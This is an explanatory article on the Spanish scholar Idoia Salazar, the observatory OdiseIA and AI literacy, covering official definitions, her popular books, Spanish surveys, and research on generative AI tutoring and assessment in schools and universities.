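# Idoia Salazar on AI literacy and teaching society about AI

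## Who Idoia Salazar is and what AI literacy means

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish journalism scholar who teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid and is president of OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. Since about 2019 she has argued in books, lectures and campaigns that ordinary people need a basic understanding of artificial intelligence (AI), and that much of the fear of it comes from prejudices that knowledge could remove. This understanding, usually called AI literacy, is the knowledge and judgement a person needs to use AI sensibly, question its results and recognise its risks.

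### From digital newspapers to AI ethics

Salazar came to AI from journalism, in which she has a doctorate. According to Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid whose director sat on OdiseIA's first board, she built her career in the digital media of the PRISA group, which owns the newspaper *El País*, and ran research and development there. She worked on European Union projects about the semantic web, an effort to label online information so that programs can identify what it refers to instead of just matching words. In 2006, long before she wrote about robots, she published a book about the information that ordinary search engines fail to find.

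At CEU San Pablo University, Salazar teaches in the communication faculty's international degrees and leads the research group SIMPAIR (Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics). According to Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar*, the group's main concern is the need for a multicultural approach to AI ethics. In an early article for Fundación Pablo VI, she writes that some ethical principles are universal while others depend on culture or place, and that a program that analyses data better than any person still cannot, "at least for the moment", supply the context that makes a decision acceptable to a society. She also heads an international chair on the challenges and risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request). The university won the chair with the consultancy Deloitte.

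The World Economic Forum's profile page *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia* lists her work on Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies and regulators try out the rules on real AI systems, and on the design of AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI. It also names her as co-founder and joint chief executive of Raight.ai, a company that takes on responsible-AI projects, so she has a commercial as well as an academic stake in the field.

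OdiseIA launched on 17 September 2019 at Google's campus in Madrid. In its report on the event, Fundación Pablo VI described OdiseIA as an independent non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals who wanted to watch over the good use of AI. The foundation attributed public unease about AI to novels and films, poor information, the confusion of AI with robotics, and the novelty of machines that make decisions.

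Biographies differ on whether Salazar founded or co-founded the observatory. The World Economic Forum and MIT Sloan Management Review call her the founder, and she signed her early article that way. Global CIO Forum and the European Science-Media Hub's *Idoia Ana Salazar García* call her a co-founder, which fits the record better. The first board also included the computer scientist Asunción Gómez, the air force colonel Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, several others, and Richard Benjamins, who led the responsible use of AI at Telefónica and later wrote two popular books with her. A later notice from Fundación Pablo VI credits the observatory to a group of professionals that included Salazar. She became its president and public voice.

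According to that later notice, more than 150 experts are connected with the association, and the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers is one of its institutional partners. CEU San Pablo University mentions activities with Google, Microsoft, Telefónica and IBM. These ties do not discredit what OdiseIA teaches, but they are useful context for it. Its declared purpose is to promote AI, provided that people use it responsibly. Readers who expect a watchdog hostile to the industry will misread much of what Salazar writes.

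### Two official definitions

Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines AI literacy as "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons, given their respective rights and obligations under the Act, "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and "to gain awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI" and the harm it can cause. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer uses one professionally, and an affected person is someone subject to its use, such as a loan applicant whose file a program scores.

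In *Alfabetización en IA*, a chapter that the Spanish research foundation Funcas published in 2026, the Galician AI researcher Francisco Bellas points out that the term "deployer" includes a teacher who uses an AI tool with pupils and a head teacher who makes the tool available to staff. He says many professionals are surprised to learn that they are deployers.

The European Commission and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, released an AI literacy framework for schools in 2025. Its definition of AI literacy, as Bellas quotes it, covers the technical knowledge, durable skills and forward-looking attitudes that people need to do well in a world influenced by AI. The framework lists 22 competences in four domains (understanding AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it) and will be the basis for PISA's 2029 assessment of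 media and AI literacy. Education ministries tend to have schools teach what PISA measures, so the framework may well matter more in classrooms than the Act does.

The two definitions overlap but differ. The Act ties literacy to a person's role and legal position, and it explicitly mentions harm. The framework is about growing up with AI. It adds attitudes to knowledge and skill, and its goals for pupils include designing AI as well as using it. An adult who is neither at school nor handling AI for an employer is only partly covered. Such an adult counts as an affected person under Article 3, but the framework was written for others, and the duty that Article 4 placed on employers concerns the people who operate AI for them.

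Bellas also complains that the framework leaves out engineering. It draws on computing, digital communication, responsibility, data, the design of solutions, and ethics. He says that AI will soon be inside household robots and vehicles, and that a course built around ChatGPT will quickly become outdated.

### Knowing, using and declining

AI literacy covers knowing how an AI system works, using it well, and judging when not to use it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others.

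Bellas uses a vacuum cleaner to illustrate knowledge. Someone who understands the difference between a machine that adapts to its surroundings and one that follows fixed instructions can tell whether a product sold as "autonomous" and "with AI" is really either. He thinks most people lack this knowledge, and that a large part of the population, including teachers and students, equates AI with ChatGPT.

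In one of Bellas's examples of skilled use, a student revising photosynthesis gives a chatbot her class notes and asks for five short questions. She tells it to wait for her answers, correct them against the notes, and state plainly when the notes do not cover a point. Her skill is in giving the chatbot context and leaving it little room to make things up. She does not need to know neural network theory, and according to Bellas the chatbot can even draft the instructions for her.

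Official texts give the least attention to deciding against using AI. The Act's phrase "informed deployment" can include a decision not to deploy, but only by implication. Salazar was blunter in a lecture to the rectors of Latin America's main Catholic universities, telling them that "AI is not for everything", as CEU San Pablo University reported. One reason, according to Bellas, is that some abilities need regular practice, and people who leave that practice to a machine gradually lose them, as pilots and surgeons can. This loss is called deskilling.

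Some evidence suggests that knowledge does not produce the other two abilities by itself. Oficina C's *Artificial intelligence and education* (2024), a report by the science and technology office of Spain's Congress, cites research in which people kept trusting an algorithm's judgement when it was wrong, even if they had information about how it reached its decisions. Bellas adds that users are better able to catch mistakes the more they know about the subject. A historian may spot a false date in a chatbot's answer without knowing how the chatbot works, while an engineer who could explain the program in detail may miss it. This is awkward for Salazar, who relies mainly on explanation.

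### How a system learns, and why it makes fluent mistakes

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning system adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples it is given. In deep learning, the most successful branch, the system finds patterns without anyone specifying in advance which features of the data matter. Flaws in the examples carry over into the results. Oficina C gives the case of a face-recognition system trained mostly on images of white men, which performs worse on women, especially women who are not white.

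A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns by predicting the next word in a stretch of text. It compares each prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts its billions of internal numbers, or parameters, to make the correct word more likely. After enough repetitions over a vast quantity of text from the internet, it can write whole essays by predicting one word after another. Human trainers then refine its responses.

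The same exercise explains why the model's mistakes read so well. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of an answer recur in millions of documents, so the model learns them thoroughly. A fact such as the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century mayor may occur once or not at all. The model has still learned the form of the answer (a day, a month and a year) and can fill it with a plausible date, so the sentence looks exactly like a true one. Oficina C observed in 2024 that these models always produced an answer, seldom produced clarifying questions, and seldom gave reliable information about their level of certainty.

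The office wrote that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained incorrect information, but that figure comes from an early generation of models and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Developers have since added web search and models that reason before they reply, and Bellas wants users to know when to choose a reasoning model over one that answers instantly. The office also claims that language models "do not really understand language", but that is a separate philosophical dispute, and the explanation of errors doesn't depend on it. It is enough to understand that a fluent sentence isn't evidence that anyone checked the fact. In a survey that the office cites, only 56% of students thought that generative AI could sometimes give them false information.

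### How the subject reached Spain's public agenda

Spain was funding digital training before it said much about AI. According to Oficina C, the National Digital Skills Plan had a budget of €1.412 billion between 2021 and 2024. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 shifted the discussion to AI, and it probably did more to make politicians aware of AI literacy than any campaign could have.

The Congress report followed in October 2024. The chamber's governing Bureau picks the topics of this series, so the choice is a sign of parliamentary interest. The office reviewed 209 documents, consulted 19 experts and devoted a section to AI literacy. It concluded that people need the basics to use AI safely, to see how it affects them and to "demystify" it. Demystifying AI means replacing ideas from science fiction or alarm with a plain account of what it does, and the office was thinking especially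 of the habit of attributing human qualities to programs. At the time, only 15 countries had approved or were developing school curricula on AI, and in Spain its regulated introduction was still pending.

The office acknowledged that little research supported the recommendation. Studies of machine-learning lessons before university were scarce and came mostly from secondary schools, and many gave little detail about what pupils had learned. One of the better Spanish examples was LearningML, a free platform on which pupils train simple models themselves. An online workshop with 135 children and teenagers produced good results, which is encouraging, but it was only one workshop and took place during the pandemic.

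By the time Bellas wrote for Funcas, AI literacy had become a matter of law and economics as well as schooling. He presents it as a counterweight to companies that have every incentive to speed up adoption. The teaching he describes is limited. Since 2023, Galicia has offered a subject on AI in the last year of compulsory secondary school and the first year of the *bachillerato*. Valencia teaches some AI within a subject on programming and robotics, and Madrid and Andalusia have similar courses running or planned. All of these are optional and depend on what each school chooses to offer. He finds no regulated provision for primary pupils, university students or adults. He does not prescribe a remedy because, he says, remedies need research and practical evidence that do not yet exist.

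### Salazar's thesis and her audiences

Salazar had settled on her thesis well before either text appeared. She holds that AI is a tool that extends human abilities, much as the printing press and the washing machine did, and that people will keep making the important decisions for as long as they choose to. For her, the question is whether we *should* let algorithms decide important matters, not whether they will one day be able to. She believes a society can answer it sensibly only if its members know what AI does; otherwise prejudice delays the benefits. When presenting her book on the robot revolution, she said that if citizens hear about the advantages and drawbacks without so much jargon, the transition may be "a gentle stroll" rather than a social divide. Her recent interviews are still both enthusiastic and cautious. In *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si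 no aprovecha la IA*, the journalist Raúl Casado (2026) reports her view that the world cannot face climate change or health crises without the best technologies. In *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, Macarena Baena (2026) reports her warning that a model can simulate empathy and affection, and that nobody should mistake the simulation for feeling. Salazar expects people who understand AI to welcome it, but someone who understands how fluent mistakes arise might reasonably trust it less.

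She addresses three audiences. She offers the general public popular books and, since October 2026, the OdiseIA4Human movement, which OdiseIA (2026) announced as a passage "from alarm to action". Students and their teachers need training in generative AI and a sense of where it should not be used. Professionals are responsible for how they use it, and she holds that in fields such as health and law, people and machines should continue to share the harder decisions.

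## Explaining AI to the general public

Salazar argues to the general public that people fear AI more because of prejudice than because of facts, and that a plain explanation of its benefits and drawbacks corrects the prejudice. She says informed people then adopt AI, and society does not split between those who can live with it and those who can't. She makes this argument most fully in her statement about *La revolución de los robots* (2019), the first of her three popular books on the subject and the only one she wrote without Richard Benjamins.

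Fundación Pablo VI, rather than Salazar herself, described the fear of AI as understandable but in many cases closer to prejudice than to fact when it presented the book. Salazar says the transition will "possibly" be smooth if someone explains the drawbacks too. She also accepts that one of the fears is justified, because machines will take over some mechanical jobs and some low-impact decisions. She adds that new work will appear in handling the machines' data, much as new work appeared in earlier industrial revolutions.

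Any of the steps can fail even if the others succeed. A person can give up every idea taken from science fiction and still fear AI, or lose that fear and still not want the product.

### Popular fears, one at a time

In *El mito del algoritmo* (2020), Benjamins and Salazar go through popular fears about AI chapter by chapter: machines that lie, total surveillance, killer robots, machines that outdo us, being fired by a robot, robot lovers, and the "singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence permanently surpasses ours. One chapter instead describes how data can help in epidemics and famines. The subtitle plays on *cuentos* (tales) and *cuentas* (reckonings), and according to the back cover, the book will help readers dismantle their "unfounded fears".

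A typical chapter opens with something frightening and then asks whether it has any basis. The first begins with Stephen Hawking's warning that fully developed AI could end the human race, followed by a scene in which humanity has lost control. The authors then take a much more cautious position than the back cover, calling this a myth that is not necessarily false or impossible, but not necessarily true or plausible either.

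Their method works best on political manipulation. They compare two American presidential campaigns. In 2012 Barack Obama's team invited volunteers to sign in through Facebook, which gave it their home towns, birth dates, interests and lists of friends. The team used this information to build a database of tens of millions of people and predict who would respond to which message. Commentators admired the innovation. Four years later Donald Trump's campaign also relied on Facebook, and many people called it manipulation. The authors ask how different the two campaigns really were. They also explain how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to build psychological profiles, so that false stories could reach the people most inclined to believe them. They conclude that no detection tool will be enough and that readers of news still need educating.

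The chapter's explanation of political targeting demystifies AI well, because it replaces a vague dread of "the algorithm" with a mechanism that anyone can follow. But someone who finishes the chapter probably worries more about targeting, even though they know more about it.

Elsewhere the book blurs the difference between a program and a robot, which a book meant to clear up confusions about AI should not do. The chapter on competition with machines starts with a score of Robots 1, Humanity 0, and reaches a draw by listing collaborations. Two of these involve computer programs with no body: Heliograf, which the book calls a robot and which produced about 850 articles for *The Washington Post* in its first year, and a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech that students discovered had been "a robot" all along.

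The epilogue is a short story set in the late twenty-first century, in which a conscious superintelligence called Sybil has gained supremacy over humans and every other algorithm. Sybil believes it is saving people from an extinction they were rushing towards, and cannot see why they object. It once tried to become human to understand them, but failed. Benjamins and Salazar present this openly as a tale and say that nobody knows what will happen. Sybil is also more interesting than the usual killer robot, since its intentions are good. Even so, a reader who picked up the book to get rid of ideas from science fiction finishes it with a story about a machine that rules the world.

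### A week with the algorithm

The second joint book, *El algoritmo y yo* (2021), moves from people's fears about AI to their daily habits, following a week of ordinary life. Monday covers artificial companions and work, Tuesday covers health, and Wednesday covers education. Thursday covers ethics and regulation, including the European Commission's proposal for what became the AI Act. The remaining days cover shopping, travel and leisure. Each day ends with a "quick guide to coexistence", a page or two of advice.

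Tuesday's guide, which addresses professionals separately, advises citizens to decide explicitly whether an AI system may use their data. They should not be afraid to question its results, and should ask their doctor why the system reached its conclusion, whether or not they like the answer. They should also consider letting researchers use their data in anonymised form, because future patients may benefit. The authors admit that this is slightly at odds with guarding one's privacy. A strength of the book is that it gives citizens questions to ask without requiring them to know how a neural network learns.

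In their closing recommendations, the authors write that not everything should rest on AI, and that people should first work out what problem they want to solve and whether they have enough data to solve it with AI. They also say people should keep practising decision-making, or their reasoning will weaken and they may become "very easy to dominate". The authors foresee "gyms of the mind", like the ones we have for muscles. An algorithm's recommendation is only an option, they write, and the final responsibility will always be the user's, "at least for now".

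That last piece of advice suits a film recommendation but not a loan applicant whom a bank's program has turned down, because she has no option to weigh and the decision is not hers. The Friday chapter partly makes up for this by turning to companies. The authors ask what a social network should do once it discovers that its product causes addiction or tunnel vision, and observe that no company has answered explicitly.

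### Three ways of recommending a film

The book's most practical lesson is about recommendation algorithms, which use data about people and items to choose what to show someone next. Salazar and Benjamins distinguish three kinds and give advice on each.

A content-based system recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. For example, it might recommend another heist film to someone who has watched five. The advice is to watch plenty of films you like early on, so that the system starts from good examples, and to label items where the service allows it, since better labels improve the matches.

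Profile-based recommendation starts with information about a person, such as age, location or stated interests. Users can fill in the profile themselves instead of having the service infer it, and can rate its suggestions from one to five stars. If they do so consistently, the system learns what they like and dislike.

Collaborative filtering recommends what other people chose after choosing the same things as you. The authors say that users "can't do much" about this kind of recommendation, because it depends on what those people watch or buy. This is only partly true, as a small example shows.

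Suppose Marta has given a thriller five stars and a musical one star. Luis has rated both exactly as she did, and Carmen has rated them the other way round. Luis then gives a new film five stars, and Carmen gives it one. A common version of collaborative filtering predicts Marta's rating by averaging the others' ratings, giving more weight to people whose past ratings resemble hers. If Luis gets a weight of 0.9 and Carmen 0.1, the prediction is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars, and the film appears on Marta's screen. If Marta reverses her two old ratings, the weights swap, the prediction drops to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 stars, and the film disappears. Luis and Carmen haven't changed their ratings, so the prediction drops only because Marta's own choices changed whom the system matches her with.

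The authors seem to have meant another version, the list under a product that shows what its other buyers also bought. One customer among millions cannot change that list, but her history influences which products' lists the service uses to fill her home page. She can therefore influence her suggestions by deleting a present for a nephew from her purchases, giving the children their own profile, marking a suggestion as unwanted, or rating more of what she watches. Her control is still limited. She cannot see who her "neighbours" are, and the service may give more weight to minutes watched than to stars. Large services also usually blend several methods, so she rarely knows which one produced a given suggestion.

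The error matters because the book is about taking back control, but it says readers have almost none over one of the most common systems they meet.

The advice on data that follows is sounder. The authors explain that more data generally means better recommendations, but each person has to decide how much she is comfortable sharing, and the algorithm belongs to the provider however closely it is tailored to her. People consent more easily to the use of details they typed in, such as a name and address, than of traces they leave by clicking and watching. The authors simplify the law when they present consent as the rule and the provider's "legitimate interest" as the exception. The EU's data protection regulation lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, including carrying out a contract. Since then, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at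 least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling.

### Her message in 2026

Public alarm about AI was much louder by the autumn of 2026. In Mayo (2026), *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, a report for the Spanish news agency EFE on 20 September, four experts considered whether AI might wipe out humanity. EFE published Casado's interview with Salazar the same day, under a headline with the opposite warning, that humanity will disappear only if it fails to use AI.

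Headlines simplify, and Salazar's underlying claim about climate change and health crises is much easier to defend. Needing good technology to fight an epidemic does not mean that we would die out without AI. The line is also odd coming from someone who has spent years asking people to be less apocalyptic, because it gives readers who already fear AI another reason to fear extinction.

OdiseIA announced OdiseIA4Human two weeks later, on 5 October, describing it as an international movement for "less paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. The announcement introduces "human–human alignment", the idea that people need to agree among themselves on which values to protect and what limits to set before they ask technology to conform to human values. Salazar says people have "rightly" talked about the risks for years and should now agree on the future they want.

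This changes her view of the problem. In the books, she saw the obstacle as mostly ignorance, which explanation can fix. Explanation doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements about values, because two people can understand face recognition equally well and still disagree about whether the police should have it.

The programme is mostly about work. A report will examine how AI affects jobs between 2027 and 2030 and look ahead to 2035. A competition will invite entrants to invent professions that combine human abilities with AI. It absorbs an existing prize from the university chair that Salazar heads. A summit on 23 February 2027 will bring together research, practical experience and the competition's finalists. The fourth part is a community open to anyone who wants to contribute. A retired person who wants to know whether to believe a chatbot will find little here beyond that community,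 and the books would serve her better. OdiseIA's opening statement that using AI "is no longer an option" is hard to reconcile with the authors' earlier advice that not everything should rest on it.

In the interview of 4 December, Salazar returns to plain explanation. Baena's headline quotes her: "No AI loves you; it only calculates you." She and Benjamins had made the same point in more detail in *El mito del algoritmo*, where they discussed Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen and that can show more than sixty emotions on its face. They explained that its software analyses conversations and extracts data to improve later replies. The 2026 version fits in a headline and is more useful than the one about extinction, because it gives a lonely person who remembers it a reason to be careful about what they confide and how much they rely on the replies.

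### Worried people who use it anyway

Salazar's three steps assume that fear holds people back from AI. Spanish surveys give only weak support for this.

Fundación BBVA's *Estudio sobre actitudes hacia la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2026) found that, at the beginning of 2026, AI worried 49% of the 2,000 people in the sample and excited 16%. Another 13% were indifferent and 21% had no settled opinion. Worry is common, as Salazar says, but half the sample had used a chatbot, and about four in ten used one frequently. More respondents expected AI to improve society (47%) than to make it worse (39%), and 79% expected it to improve medicine and health. Many of the worried must also expect some benefit.

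Use is also growing quickly, though Spain is not yet literate in AI. Funcas (2026) found that the share of people in Spain who used ChatGPT frequently doubled from 14% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. Among men it rose from 16% to 27%, and among women from 11% to 28%.

For *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the national polling institute, CIS, asked 4,004 people which feelings technological progress aroused in them and let them name up to three. Interest was the most common, named by 68.3%, while 67.2% named uncertainty, 58.4% worry, 34.4% fear and only 27.1% trust. The question was about technology in general, so these figures don't measure fear of AI. Still, uncertainty was about twice as common as fear, which is better news for Salazar because explanation can help with uncertainty.

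Lodeiro-Vázquez and colleagues (2026) used this CIS survey to study how knowledge of AI relates to attitudes toward it. They found that fear predominated among people over 65 and people with only basic schooling. They call for fairer access to digital literacy, which is close to what Salazar wants. But basic schooling is not the same as ignorance of AI, since it also goes with lower pay and fewer ways of changing jobs, and the researchers see existing social inequality in the results. They conclude that the role of knowledge, and even more that of the technology's perceived legitimacy, needs further research.

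### What knowledge does to enthusiasm

The most direct test of her last step contradicted it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) examined cross-country data and ran six studies, and found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. This pattern held across a broad range of measures of receptivity. In four initial surveys, people had expected the opposite. ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI* explains that literacy here meant objective knowledge of AI, and receptivity meant interest in having AI carry out tasks.

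Tully and colleagues found that awe explained the result. People who know little about AI are more likely to see something magical in a program that does what seems to need a human being, such as writing a poem. Someone who knows that the program predicts one word after another is less impressed. Differences in people's beliefs about AI's capability, ethics or danger to humanity did not explain the result. The result changed for tasks that people don't think of as distinctly human.

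This is a serious problem for Salazar, who wants to demystify AI so that people will welcome it. Longoni and her co-authors warn that demystifying it may reduce its appeal, and even suggest that companies might do better to aim at customers who know less. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the question for marketers of when excitement about AI's "magic" becomes misleading. To her credit, Salazar has chosen the less profitable approach, although her observatory has ties with companies that sell AI.

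The research compares people who already differ in what they know about AI, rather than following the same people as they learn, so it does not show that a book or a course puts people off. The exception for less human tasks may also help Salazar's case, because the benefits she talks about most, such as predicting epidemics or managing the climate, depend largely on calculation, and people can want them without being in awe of AI.

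Her warnings against trusting AI too much answer part of the finding. If the aim is sensible use, some loss of enthusiasm is a success. A reader who confides in AI less after learning that it doesn't love her has learned what Salazar wanted to teach. But the same warnings make her prediction less likely. She can't count on people to adopt AI more readily while telling them to question every result, keep practising their own judgement and do without AI where it isn't needed. Her case for teaching people to judge AI better is stronger than her prediction that they will accept it.

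### Fears with good grounds

Some fears about AI are reasonable. Diario Sabemos' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial destruir a la humanidad?* (2026) argues that there are reasons to demand controls, but that no evidence sets a date for human extinction or proves that disaster is inevitable. That is true, and it should calm anyone who has read that humanity will end in a particular year. But most of the worry remains, because people take precautions against many things that are not inevitable.

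In the Thursday chapter of *El algoritmo y yo*, Salazar and Benjamins cover malicious uses of AI, its use in war, and the concentration of power and wealth in a few very large companies. These concerns do not come from misunderstanding how the technology works, and a clear explanation may well make them more vivid.

Their own account of Facebook shows the limits of explanation. When a volunteer signed in to the Obama campaign's site, the campaign also obtained her network of friends. Cambridge Analytica collected data through an app, largely from people who had not used it but whose friends had. A user could have understood profiling, read every quick guide and refused the app, and a less careful friend would still have handed over her data. She needed a rule to stop the company from collecting it.

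## Generative AI in schools and universities

Teachers can support AI literacy in ways a popular book can't, by choosing which tools pupils use, watching how they use them, and testing what they can do without them. Salazar was counting on schools before ChatGPT existed. In the "Wednesday" chapter of *El algoritmo y yo* (Anaya Multimedia, 2021), she and Benjamins call education one of the main keys to bringing new technologies into society successfully. They write that with the right policies, people will learn to use what is good in these technologies and discard what is harmful, but that if people fail to prepare, they will end up overwhelmed and probably lost in a thickening fog.

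### Artificial teachers, as of 2021

The authors hope above all for personalisation. They write that AI, given enough data about pupils, can tailor lessons to each pupil and plan the route through a course that brings the best results with the least risk of dropping out. It can also show which teaching materials work and which need improving.

Tutoring programs often choose exercises by estimating what a pupil already knows. Suppose a program estimates a 40% chance that Ana has mastered adding fractions. It assumes that pupils who have mastered the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and that the others get 20% right by luck. If Ana answers correctly, that could come from mastery (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or luck (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so the program raises its estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, and gives her something harder. If she answers wrongly, the estimate drops to about 8% and she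 gets more practice. Either way, Ana does every exercise herself. Most of the trouble since 2022 comes from the fact that a chatbot can do the exercises for her.

Salazar and Benjamins were less impressed by robots. They had seen how closely pupils listen when a humanoid robot explains something, and they valued that attention at a time when phones and social networks distract pupils. But they expected that as the novelty faded, the effect would shrink to occasional moments that stir pupils' imagination. They wrote that the human factor would remain very important. They also mentioned small robots such as Ozobot, which children use to learn programming.

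Their doubts about robot teachers have held up well. They were less accurate in repeating a forecast from a Stanford University study that AI would become common in classrooms alongside educational robots, intelligent tutoring systems and virtual reality. Much of the AI arrived on pupils' own phones, as a general-purpose chatbot not designed for schools. Periódico Avenida (2025) reported a survey by Empantallados, a Spanish initiative on families and screens, and the polling firm GAD3, in which 85% of adolescents used generative AI at least once a week. A pupil at a Madrid secondary school said that all his friends did their homework with it. He made much better use of it himself, having ChatGPT correct his maths exams to see where he had gone wrong.

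### Exercising the mind

At the end of the book, Salazar and Benjamins say that society must replace old educational norms still in general use. The new framework would combine traditional knowledge with creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration, and people would keep learning at any age and in any profession.

Educators had been recommending those four skills for years, and little in the list is specific to AI. The word "combine" matters more, because pupils still need to know facts even when a machine can supply them. A pupil who knows nothing about the Spanish Civil War can't think critically about a chatbot's account of it.

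The authors warn that people who stop making decisions become easy to dominate, and they base this on a comparison with the body. Machines took over much of our physical work, and our muscles are now weaker than they were in the seventeenth century. Phones then began storing the numbers we used to remember, and now AI is taking over decisions.

This argument holds only if people lose an ability by handing it over and the loss makes them easier to control. The comparison with phones supports only the first point, since forgetting a cousin's number makes hardly anyone easier to dominate. But people are easy to overcharge if they can't check a bill, and easy to mislead if they can't follow an argument. The warning is therefore convincing for some abilities but not others, and a school would have to decide which ones to protect.

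Schools are already more or less the "gyms of the mind" that the authors foresee. A teacher asks fifteen-year-olds to write about *Don Quixote* because reading the book and building an argument about it is good for them, not because anyone needs another essay. If a chatbot writes the essay, the pupil gets almost nothing out of it, even though the teacher receives what she asked for.

### "Not at all an Oracle"

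Salazar discussed generative AI in a 2023 lecture in Salta, Argentina, at the opening of the twentieth general assembly of ODUCAL, the organisation of Catholic universities in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to CEU, she spoke to the rectors about what these models offer students and professors in class and the incidents that misuse could cause. She asked for proper training in using the models "where and when applicable". She said that AI is "not at all an 'Oracle'" and can make mistakes "just like humans", so it should support students and professors rather than replace them.

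"Where and when" is the most useful part of this because it means students also have to learn when not to use a chatbot. Most lessons on writing good prompts leave that out.

The warning about oracles was also needed, since many students in the survey Oficina C cited didn't expect generative AI to give false information. But "just like humans" is misleading, because a chatbot can give a wrong date in the same tone as a right one. A good teacher who doesn't know a date will usually say so, or at least hesitate, and pupils learn what the hesitation means.

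Some models do this far more than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can decline to answer. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

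A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If a model with this rate answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer 8 times. A model with a rate of 11% that answers only 40 correctly would give about 7 wrong answers, but it would leave the student without an answer 53 times. The questions are also much harder than most homework, on which all these models would do better.

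Salazar's warning that "AI is not an Oracle" still applies to some of the best models available three years later, but it is less adequate on its own than it was. When chatbots made mistakes constantly, anyone could learn to distrust one by using it for an afternoon. A student who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next, and she can't work out from the warning which answer to doubt. A school can help by choosing a model that more often answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, and by having pupils question it about something they know well, such as their own town.

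### A support tool, with and without restrictions

Her other recommendation, that AI should support students, has been tested better than most ideas in this field. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey. In each maths session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on the same material without help.

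One group practised with books and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solutions, teachers' advice about common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both versions ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the trial took place in autumn 2023.

During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils who had only books, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. But in the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the pupils with books, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them. Many in the GPT Base group had just asked for the answer, and they didn't realise that they had learned less.

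GPT-4, now an old model, solved only about half of these problems correctly. Current models would make few mistakes on them, which would raise the practice scores. But there is little reason to expect exam results to improve, since copying a correct solution is no better exercise than copying a wrong one. If anything, a more reliable chatbot makes copying more tempting. Developers have since built modes that behave more like GPT Tutor. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks students questions and leads them through a problem in steps, though they can switch it off at any time.

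In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi (2025) reported more encouraging results from a later trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When they got stuck on maths, some pupils could chat with a human tutor. For others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor checked it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with little or no editing. Pupils who had LearnLM's help then solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone.

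This is close to what Salazar and Benjamins imagined in 2021, with personal help for each pupil and a teacher still in charge. But the trial was small, and the company that made the model helped run it. A trained adult also read every message, which no parent or teacher does when a teenager uses a chatbot late at night.

Both trials point to a weakness in Salazar's description of good use, which contrasts supporting students and professors with replacing them. GPT Base replaced the pupils' effort, even though the teacher was still in the room and the pupils who used it would surely have called it support. A school needs to know which part of the work the pupil still does herself, and the term "support tool" doesn't specify that.

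Her older warning about exercising the mind is better supported. The Turkish pupils who let the chatbot do the thinking learned less, as she and Benjamins would have predicted. However, the book is about adults who lose a skill they had, while the trial is about pupils who failed to acquire one over a few sessions, which is the more serious problem for a school.

### Bans, exams and minimum ages

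Spanish universities decided fairly early against a general ban. According to El Mundo's *Las universidades, ante el ChatGPT* (2024), 75% of students and 36% of teaching staff were already using AI. Crue, the association of Spanish university rectors, said universities should teach students to use it, partly to prepare them for working life. The European University Association had called prohibition useless a year earlier.

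The argument that students will use generative AI anyway is strong for coursework, because a university can't supervise what students do at home, but weak for exams, where an invigilator can watch them. El Mundo reported that professors were returning to older methods such as the oral exam to prevent fraud, and Daniel Crespo, then rector of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, expected ChatGPT to lead to more oral work. An oral exam is hard to fake because the examiner can ask why the student chose one method over another, but at twenty minutes per student, a class of 120 takes forty hours to examine.

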